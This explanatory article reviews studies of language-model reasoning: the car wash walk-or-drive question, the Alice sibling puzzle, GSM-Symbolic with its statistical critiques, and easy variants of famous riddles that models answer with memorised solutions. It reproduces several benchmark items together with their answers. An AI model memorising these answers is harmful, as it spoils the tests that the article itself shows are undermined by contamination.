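Ten calls are too few to support Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero. A model that answers correctly 10% of the time will still score zero in about 35% of such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33, also failed all 20 times Jo asked it about a car wash 100 metres away. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up gave a strong hint, but the model clearly had the knowledge it needed.

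Models are also harder to compare at their default settings because providers choose different temperatures. One model may change its answer more often than another partly for that reason.

Opper has a commercial interest in the result. The article ends by recommending "context engineering", which means supplying a model with examples and background information, and Opper sells tools for this. A finding that most models are unreliable on their own helps sell those tools. However, the company put the data from every run online, so anyone can check the counts.

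### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Two of the 11 models that passed the first round gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Sonar and Sonar Pro cited studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency and argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Sonar made the same argument in all ten later calls but concluded that the user should walk. Sonar Pro also used this argument in its four right answers. If the test had also required the right reason, 9 models would have passed the first round, and Sonar Pro would have scored 0 out of 10 in the later calls.

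Some models mentioned a car going through the wash but still recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. In Jo's test, about 10% of the wrong answers mentioned that the car had to be there but still recommended walking. About 70% discussed only the distance, and the remaining 20% added arguments about fuel or the environment.

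*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) counts how often answers give both the right verdict and the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 100-metre question 20 times under a long set of instructions. It recommended driving in 6 answers and mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash in 7. Only 2 did both, about as many as would be expected if the verdict and the reason were unrelated. Software scored the answers by searching for set phrases, so it may have misread a few.

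A model could also score perfectly by always recommending the car. Li and colleagues tested for this habit with 100 pairs of everyday choices. The versions in each pair differ by one small edit that reverses the sensible answer, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in every sample when the hidden requirement applied. When the edit removed the requirement, the model still acted as if it applied 18% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. Its ten out of ten in Opper's test may therefore partly reflect a general preference for the cautious option.

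### How 10,000 people answered

A common response to the car wash test was that people would fail it too. Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a much higher figure.

Seven models beat that score, five with 10 out of 10 and two with 8. The other 46 fell below it, although the article gives the number as 48.

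The people surveyed had little reason to think hard. Rapidata shows its surveys inside mobile apps, where users can answer a question instead of watching an advert, and they get no extra reward for a correct answer. Some of the 28.5% probably saw "50 meters" and tapped "walk". Others may have misread the question, struggled with the language or answered as a joke.

Attentive people probably do better than models, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues had 22 trained, paid raters judge similar choices, and the raters picked the option that met the hidden requirement 96.5% of the time. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four out of five raters agreed.

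GPT-5 answered the question ten times, while each person in the survey answered only once, so the two results measure different things. Wunderlich writes that GPT-5, with 7 right answers out of 10, was about as reliable as the average human, but the survey doesn't show how consistently each person would answer. Perhaps 71.5% of people would always say "drive" and the rest never would, or perhaps many people would sometimes change their answer. Asking the same people again would not settle this cleanly, because they would remember their first answer.

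### Could the car already be at the car wash?

The most common objection is that the question is ambiguous, because it leaves out where the car is and even whether the user wants to wash it at the car wash. People rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a cooperative listener might assume an unusual situation, such as the car already being there and the user going to collect it. On this view, "walk" is a reasonable answer, and the 28.5% of people who chose it were not all careless.

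If ambiguity caused the error, stating where the car is should remove it. Jo tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of 0.7, using a car wash 100 metres away, and sampled 20 answers to each version of the prompt. The model never recommended driving when given the question alone or when also told to act as an expert adviser. When Jo then added a user profile stating that Sarah was at home and her 2022 Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 answers.

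Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0 and 6 correct answers about one time in fifty, so the profile probably helped. But the model still gave the wrong answer in 14 of the 20 samples that included the car's location, so ambiguity can explain only a minority of its failures.

One weakness of the test is that the profile was in the system prompt, separate from the question, and included other details. Some users who put the car's location in the question itself reported that models that had failed before then answered correctly, mostly after a single try. Li and colleagues wrote a version that says the car is parked at home, but it also changes the question to how to get the car to the car wash, which nearly gives away the answer.

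The wrong answers are also evidence against the objection, because their arguments only make sense if the car is with the user. According to one reply in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, starting the car and pulling out would take longer than walking. In a later Opper poll, MiniMax M2.5 answered that driving would cover the car in dust before the wash. MiMo V2.5 Pro listed not having to collect the car afterwards as an advantage of walking. These explanations do not prove how the models read the question, because the verdict may have come before the reasons.

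The question may not be perfectly clear to everyone. Li and colleagues' car wash scenario, in which the user needs a clean car before a road trip, failed their checks with human raters even after a rewrite. For a scenario to pass, raters had to agree on the answer, be confident in it and find the wording natural in several versions, including one where walking is the right answer. The published list of exclusions does not include the exact reason, so the failure may have had nothing to do with where the car was.

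### Later polls and single tries

Opper later built a website where users can ask a panel of models a question. In one *AI Roundtable Poll*, which includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 36 models answered "walk" and 13 answered "drive". Three of the 13 gave reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. GPT-5.4 pro's reason was that walking 50 metres is physically demanding.

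Several votes differ from the February results. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had each scored 10 out of 10, but both now chose "walk". GPT-5 Mini, which had scored 0 out of 10, chose "drive". In another *AI Roundtable Poll*, with only six models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both chose "drive", although both chose "walk" in the larger poll.

These reversals may not show inconsistency, because the prompts were not identical. The options read "You should walk" and "You should drive" in the large poll, and "Drive" in the small one. Each model answered only once per poll, and the set of models changed between polls. Some replies may also be listed under the wrong model. The replies listed under GPT-5.4 pro and Qwen3 Coder 30B, which come from different companies, open with the same sentence, and their second sentences differ by only two words.

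Votes in the site's debate format are not independent. In one *AI Roundtable Debate*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its vote to "drive" after reading the other models' arguments, and the result was unanimous.

Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, used ordinary chat apps and a slightly different wording, in which the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. By May 2026 the collection had 89 runs, each a single try in a new chat, and 34 failed outright.

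With thinking mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all returned the same wrong answer, word for word. Random sampling from four different models would almost never produce identical text. Horrocks concludes that the app was using one shared response path. If so, a user who repeated the question in the app would see perfectly consistent answers but learn nothing about the individual models.

Horrocks also reports that DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, and attributes the change to an update. One run in each month is not enough to establish that, because a model that passes half the time would fail the first run and pass the second a quarter of the time, even without an update. For the same reason, Grok 4.3's failure in its automatic mode and passes in its fast and expert modes may not reflect a difference between the modes.

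### Repeated tests since February

Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate depended heavily on the text around the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, it recommended driving in 100 out of 100 answers when a short prompt made it state the task before answering. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it recommended driving in 6 out of 20 answers with one and none out of 20 with the other, so its answers varied under only one of the three prompts.

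Li and colleagues collected the most recent repeated samples, testing ten models in July 2026. They excluded the car wash question, but 16 of their 100 scenarios also require some object to be at the destination. One asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Each model answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two options, at a temperature of 0.7 where the provider allowed it.

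One column in the table below shows the share of right answers on those 16 scenarios. The other two cover all 400 prompts in the test, which include four versions of every scenario. The average counts every right answer, while the last column counts only prompts that the model got right all seven times, so a gap between them is a sign that the model changed its answers.

| Model | Car-wash-type scenarios, right (%) | All prompts, average right (%) | All prompts, right seven times out of seven (%) |
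|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 97 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96 | 94 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 88 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 87 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 87 | 85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28 | 80 | 79 |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B were right every time on almost the same share of prompts. But Llama 4 Scout rarely changed its answer to the same prompt, and it got about a fifth of the prompts wrong nearly every time, while Qwen3-32B gave both verdicts on many more prompts than Llama 4 Scout did. The two Claude models were almost perfectly consistent, including on the prompts they got wrong.

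On the tyre question, the average model recommended driving in only 46% of samples. But a model's result on a single puzzle can be unrepresentative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question in all 30 of Opper's and Jo's samples, yet scored 69% on scenarios of the same type.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,145 questions with an impossible premise hidden among numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers selected questions that had made a strong model fail, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in everyday use. The scores also do not measure whether a model would give the same answer twice.

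No one seems to have published repeated samples of the car wash question for the models released in the autumn of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5. By then the question and its answer had been widely shared online for months, so a model could get it right from memory. A test of these models would need new scenarios of the same type alongside the original.

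## Does changing the numbers in a simple family puzzle change the success rate?

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, assuming they all have the same parents. The number of brothers doesn't matter, and the reasoning is the same for any numbers. Yet in 2024 GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another.

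For their 2024 paper *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues designed the puzzle to measure this kind of brittleness. The car wash tests mostly repeated one question many times, whereas this test repeats each of several versions of a question. It can therefore distinguish a model that answers every version inconsistently from one that always solves some versions and always fails others.

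### Four versions and three prompts

The main test used four versions:

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Mentioned first | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Brothers | 2 |

The researchers tested each version with three prompts. The standard prompt asked the model to solve the problem and give its answer in a fixed format. The thinking prompt also told it to think carefully and check for mistakes, and the restricted prompt told it to write only the answer. They collected at least 30 samples for each combination of model, version and prompt, and 60 in the main comparisons.

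GPT-4o had the highest average success rate, 0.649, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.431. Most models stayed below 0.2, and several, including Cohere's Command R+, never gave a right answer. The researchers estimate that a model guessing a small number would be right about 10% of the time.

The most important result, which the averages hide, is that GPT-4's success rate was close to 0 on version 3 and close to 1 on version 4 with all three prompts. With 60 samples on each side, chance can't explain this gap. GPT-4 was therefore quite consistent on each of these two versions, but brittle when the numbers changed. Two users who made up their own numbers could have reported opposite results, even after repeating their tests many times.

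On version 3, the better models usually answered 4, which leaves Alice out of the count. Taking the most common of many answers would therefore have been wrong.

The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies every logit by ten and may have widened the gap. Suppose the right answer's logit is 0.3 above the wrong one's in one version and 0.3 below it in another. The success rates would be 0.57 and 0.43 at a temperature of 1, but 0.95 and 0.05 at 0.1. A small change in the logits can then look like an almost complete loss of ability. This calculation treats the answer as a single choice, which is too simple for a model that writes out its working. The researchers report that other settings did not change the main pattern.

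### What the control puzzles rule out

A model might fail because it can't add, or because it can't work out family relationships. To test these explanations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They chose numbers so that the answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2.

| Control question | Right answer | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Not knowing that sisters share their brothers |
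| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Being unable to read or add the numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Not recognising from "she" that Alice is a girl |

Most models scored close to 1 on every version of all three controls, and the large swings disappeared. Even Command R+ did well. The researchers conclude that the models had all the basic skills they needed, but failed because they didn't recognise the same structure behind different numbers.

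However, none of the controls tests the hardest step in the original, which is to look at the family from the brother's point of view and notice that Alice now belongs to the group being counted. The question about Alice's sister also changes the point of view, but it asks about brothers, so forgetting Alice doesn't affect the answer. The question about girls requires counting Alice, but without changing the point of view. The control results are therefore also consistent with a weakness in this one step.

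Nezhurina and colleagues argue that a broken basic skill would hurt all versions of the puzzle equally, since every version requires it. That is true if the model lacks the skill altogether, but a model that can barely manage a step might succeed or fail depending on small details of the prompt, especially at a low temperature.

### Redundant words and larger numbers

The researchers also added the words "Alice is female". The puzzle already calls Alice "she", so this added no new information, but the average success rate still rose. The gain was especially large for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B, which improved on all four versions, while the smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near 0.

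They present this as further evidence of poor generalisation, since redundant words should not matter. But the result also fits the narrower explanation. The extra words draw attention to Alice's sex just before the model has to count her among the sisters, so they may work as a hint.

The hint did not remove the differences between versions. GPT-4o was right nearly every time on versions 2 and 4, but did much worse on versions 1 and 3. The order in which the puzzle mentions brothers and sisters can't explain this, because each pair has one puzzle that mentions brothers first and one that mentions sisters first. Versions 2 and 4 have more brothers than sisters, and they also have the smallest answers. Four versions are too few to tell which of these features matters, if either does.

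In another test, the researchers added 60 to every number, so that Alice might have 63 brothers and 66 sisters. Most models did somewhat worse on average, and their success rates still swung between versions. Llama 3 70B improved but still scored poorly.

### Related puzzles and reasoning models

A single puzzle could be a special case, so Nezhurina and colleagues wrote others like it. In one, Alice has 3 sisters and her brother Bob has 6 brothers. The question is how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is 7, because she has Bob as well as his 6 brothers. Another puzzle replaces siblings with male and female friends who all know each other. Success rates again varied widely with the numbers used.

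The puzzle with Bob also helped test for memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 after the original puzzle was public, solved the original nearly every time but did badly on the puzzle with Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original had entered its training data. To test whether training could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, including the four test versions. Its success rate on the original rose from near 0 to near 1 on most versions, but it still did poorly on the puzzle with Bob. This shows that memorisation could have produced Claude's results, but doesn't establish that it did.

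The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), replaces the restricted prompt in the main averages with a second thinking prompt. GPT-4o's average falls to 0.589 and Claude 3 Opus's rises to 0.507. GPT-4o apparently did no better when allowed to write out its working.

That version also gives more results for reasoning models. The table compares their success rates on the friends puzzle with their scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students.

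| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.647 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.798 | 0.588 |
| o1-mini | 0.636 | 0.529 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.726 | 0.003 |

Reasoning models did much better on average than ordinary models, but their results still varied widely with the numbers. A good contest score also did not reliably predict success on the friends puzzle. The distilled Qwen model solved most of the contest problems but almost never solved the puzzle.

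Two harder puzzles separated the models further. One asks how many cousins Alice has. In one version, Alice has a sister and a brother, and her mother's childless sister has 6 nephews and nieces. Three of these are Alice and her siblings, which leaves 3 cousins. Her father's brother has 2 sons and 5 nephews and nieces, which gives 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 more, for a total of 7. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had average success rates below 0.2, and o1-mini was close to 0. The larger o1-preview was right nearly every time on all six versions.

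The other puzzle concerns two circles of colleagues, Alice's and Bob's, with a woman named Matilda in both. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has, and only the number of Alice's female colleagues changes between versions. The success rate of o3-mini was above 0.9 when that number was 1 and below 0.1 when it was 6. Even o1-preview's rate ranged from below 0.6 to above 0.8.

These two versions may not be equally difficult, though. If Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda, but if Alice has six, the solver has to realise that Matilda is one of the six and not a seventh. Changing a number can make a puzzle harder, which may partly explain the drop for o3-mini.

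### New names and numbers in school arithmetic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used many different questions, whereas the Alice tests take many samples of a few puzzles. They turned 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. From each template they made 50 new questions, giving 50 sets of 100. They tested 25 models, nearly all at temperature zero, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

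| Model | Original questions, right (%) | New names and numbers, right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 |

Most models did worse on the new questions. Changing only the names had little effect on the average success rate, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers suggested that the original questions had leaked into the training data, and that the models matched patterns from that data instead of reasoning formally.

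The drop was small or absent for the strongest models. GPT-4o, whose success rate on the Alice puzzle depended heavily on the version, lost only 0.1 percentage points here. Nezhurina and colleagues note this difference and suggest that training on GSM8K or similar questions may have hidden the weakness. Another possibility is that new numbers rarely cause GPT-4o to fail unless the puzzle contains a step that is difficult for the model.

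Some entries in the full results also look doubtful. For example, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have different scores on the original questions but the same score, 74.6%, on the new ones.

### How much of the drop is real?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that several of these findings were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original questions as exact and tested whether the new scores differed from it. But a score on 100 questions is uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points for a model that gets 87% right. Ivanova and colleagues recommended a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores.

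The spread between the 50 sets is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the gap of more than 12 points between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model had a 79.1% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or 4.1 points, which is more than the reported 3.0.

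In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a question should get every version right and one who does not should get every version wrong, so the spread should be almost zero. However, Gemma 2 9B sometimes answered the original question correctly but failed when only the names changed.

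This is a good reply for individual questions, because the model ran at temperature zero and random sampling can't explain those failures. But it doesn't support the claim about averages, since a model can fail on different versions of different questions and still have the same overall score.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran the test again on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty, then estimates how much changing the names and numbers alters the odds of a right answer. They repeated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the questions. Of the 20 models, 8 showed a significant change. Chance would produce about one such result among 20 models at the usual 5% threshold, so some of these changes are probably real. The other 12 models may have had smaller effects that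 100 questions were too few to detect.

They also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals, which could make the arithmetic harder. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question containing 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 = 3. After they adjusted for this score, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the calculation.

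Mirzadeh and colleagues had also looked at arithmetic and considered it a minor factor. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. For solutions with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by about 8. Larger numbers may still cause mistakes in other parts of a solution, so the two findings are compatible.

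### Extra details and the models of 2026

The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came when the researchers instead added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five, although they still count toward the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

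*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 repeat of this test on GPT-4o and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added details were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores fell about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the 945 questions. On those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

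The write-up concludes that the models had made reasonable guesses about ambiguous questions. Some of the removed questions were unclear, such as one that gave two prices for the same item. But a language model, GPT-5.5, did the filtering, and it may have removed questions because they contained the details that mislead language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% when it was used as the filter instead. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero, which makes the result more convincing, although both filters could share the same bias.

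The Alice results come from older models. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the newest model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is o3-mini, released a year earlier, and the newest open models date from the first half of 2025. The original puzzle has been public since 2024, so a current model might solve it from memory, as with the car wash question.

### A general weakness or a specific one?

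Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have a general deficit in generalisation and basic reasoning. The title of the 2024 version uses the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown", but in the text they write that the results do not show a total absence of reasoning, because the better models usually reached their right answers by correct steps. They think the ability exists but is fragile.

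Their best evidence is that the same pattern appears in several puzzles and many models, but the puzzles have much in common. In the versions with siblings, Bob, friends and colleagues, a solver who forgets to count one person gets the wrong answer. Similarly, in the cousins puzzle, the solver must remember that Alice and her siblings are among their aunt's nephews and nieces. A single weakness in keeping track of who belongs to which group could cause failures on all of these puzzles.

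GPT-4o's steady score in *GSM-Symbolic* is also evidence against a general inability to cope with new numbers. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 had trouble with this type of puzzle, and that where they could only just solve it, their success often depended on the numbers. This is still a serious fault, because users could not have predicted it from contest scores or from success on simpler family questions.

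Nezhurina and colleagues say the lack of variety in their puzzles is a key limitation. Testing the general claim would require many unrelated puzzles, chosen before anyone knew which ones the models would fail. More samples of the same four versions would not help, because 60 samples are already enough to measure the success rate on each one fairly well.

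## Why do models give the answer to the famous puzzle when asked an easier one?

In the surgeon riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to introduce the surgeon as the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is, the answer is in the question, but a model that repeats the well-known solution will say "his mother".

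Changing the numbers in the Alice puzzle doesn't change the reasoning it requires, but an edit like the one to the surgeon riddle makes the reasoning unnecessary. A model that can solve the original should find this second kind of variant easier, yet in several tests most models did much worse on it, often because they reproduced parts of the original solution.

### Chameleons that can and can't end up the same colour

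*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 changes a count's remainder after dividing by 3 in the same way as subtracting 1, so every meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount. Remainders that start out different therefore stay different, and this difference is called an *invariant* because no meeting can change it. The counts 13, 15 and 17 have remainders 1, 0 and 2. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be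 0.

The easy version changes 13 to 15, so there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, and each purple one can meet a yellow one. After 15 meetings, all 30 have turned maroon, like the original 17.

OpenAI's o1 gave the right verdict, "yes", for a bad reason. It worked out an invariant that ruled out all purple and all yellow but not all maroon, and concluded that all maroon was possible. That doesn't follow, because the same invariant also allows a group of just three purple chameleons to turn maroon, yet they can never change colour because there is no chameleon of another colour for them to meet.

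Gemini 1.5 Pro also used remainders, which only the original puzzle requires, and answered "no". It ruled out the all-maroon ending because it miscalculated the remainder of 47 divided by 3 as 1 instead of 2.

### 97 puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote an easy version of each by hand, called an "unpuzzle", changing as little of the text as possible. Each model answered every puzzle and unpuzzle. Four people marked the answers and noted whether each answer to an unpuzzle contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle.

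| Model | Originals, right (%) | Easy versions, right (%) | Wrong answers to easy versions that contained material from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 63 of 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 51 of 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 54 of 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 52 of 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 37 of 50 |
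| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 32 of 39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | Not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | Not counted |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, by 13.4 percentage points for o3 and 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 9.1 and 54.) Newer models and reasoning models generally did better, but o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still repeated almost all of the original solution on about a fifth of the easy versions. The researchers didn't count material copied from the original solutions for o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer, but their wrong answers usually matched the original puzzle's answer.

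These scores exaggerate how often a random easy edit would make a model answer wrongly. The puzzle writers had instructions to pick puzzles that models could already solve, check that large models got the edited version wrong, and try a different edit if the models got it right.

### What the wrong answers look like

In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. The easy version stops after two people, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini still answered 10.

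Another puzzle asks how many ducks there are if one duck has two others ahead of it, one has two others behind it, and one is in the middle. The answer is three, standing in a line. In the easy version, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. The model o1 still answered three, claiming that the chicken was a duck nicknamed "Chicken".

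The Linda problem is a well-known test of judgement about probability. People read a description of a politically active woman and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. In the easy version, the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the second option says only that, so it is the correct answer. o1 repeated the argument about combinations, referred to the "classic form" of the question, and chose the bank teller.

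Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given an altered river-crossing puzzle in which the boat carries 300 kg instead of the original 100 kg. It correctly calculated that the four people and their supplies weighed 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and gave the answer as five crossings instead of one.

People often altered river-crossing puzzles in this way long before chatbots. *LLM+AL* (2025) reuses versions of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed in 1998. In the original, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Giving them all different hats doesn't change the solution. If the boat needs two oars to carry two people and there is only one, the puzzle becomes impossible. If one of the missionaries is Jesus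 Christ, who can walk on water, the puzzle can be solved in seven steps.

Some current tests edit puzzles in ways that change the answer without making the change obvious. In *GIM* (2026), a person weighing 60 kg has a raft with a 70 kg limit and must get a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove across. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and the dove weigh 1 kg each, and holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The usual rules about what eats what apply. The classic puzzle takes seven crossings, but this one takes three. The person carries the goat and the dove over, returns with the dove, then takes the wolf, the cabbage and the dove, for a total load of 72 − 5 = 67 kg. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark averaged 0.796 out of 1 at their highest thinking levels. The marking gave partial credit, so this isn't a success rate.

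### The same easy puzzles in a new setting

A model might fail an easy version because it can't do the simple reasoning. To test this, Malek and colleagues had o1 and a Gemini Flash model retell the 64 easy versions whose answer was a number or a category in a new setting with the same logic. In the retold chameleon puzzle, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans meet in pairs, and whenever two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, as the purple and yellow chameleons did.

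All nine models in this test did better on the retold puzzles than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. GPT-4o gained most, going from 33% to 52%, and o3 gained least, going from 75% to 80%. The logic was the same in both versions, so the models' failures must have come partly from the wording. Familiar text probably leads a model to continue with the familiar solution.

However, the researchers kept a retelling only if the model that wrote it could solve it, and they had selected the easy versions partly because large models failed them. Both choices widen the gap between the two scores, even for models that wrote none of the retellings, because a puzzle that o1 can solve is probably easier for other models too. The borrowed material in the wrong answers is better evidence of memory, since nothing in the easy duck puzzle suggests three ducks or a duck called Chicken.

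On these 64 puzzles, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions, which doesn't fit well with its drop on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are even harder to reconcile. It got only 6 of the 97 originals wrong in the hand-marked results, but its 72% on the smaller set means about 18 wrong out of 64. The two sets of results can't come from the same answers marked in the same way. The models may have answered the puzzles again, or the answers may have been marked more strictly, so it is best to compare the scores for the 64 puzzles only with each other.

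### Phantom recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, use that name for a confident answer that reproduces a remembered solution to a puzzle it no longer fits. They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models at temperature zero. Three people marked the answers of the six commercial models:

| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
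| o3 | 89 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5 |

The five open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B). The paper describes accuracy on the unmodified puzzles as nearly perfect.

Its abstract also states that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the paper reports no test in which people solved them. The "human" scores in one of its charts are the scores that human markers gave the models' answers.

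Some of the official answers are also debatable. One variant offers a condemned man three rooms: one "full of fireplace of raging fires", one with trained shooters, and one with lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the original puzzle, the lions have gone unfed for so long that they have starved to death. GPT, Gemini and Claude all chose the lions on the grounds that the animals would be dead or harmless after three days, which is false and clearly comes from the original. But the official answer is the room with the fires, apparently because they are in a fireplace, which few readers would find obvious.

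To classify the errors, the researchers split 50 chains of working from the five open models into single steps and checked the premise and conclusion of each. About half the steps were sound. Between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion, either from a correct premise ("deductive failure") or from a wrong one ("compounded failure"). In fewer than 6%, a wrong premise happened to lead to a correct conclusion. Faulty premises most often gave too little evidence for the conclusion, and next most often made assumptions that the puzzle didn't support. The researchers used GPT-4o to automate the labelling, and it agreed with the human labels 71% of the time.

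None of these categories records whether a step came from the original solution. The counts therefore can't support the paper's claim that phantom recall dominates the errors, although several of its examples are convincing. Malek and colleagues measure this more directly by counting borrowed material.

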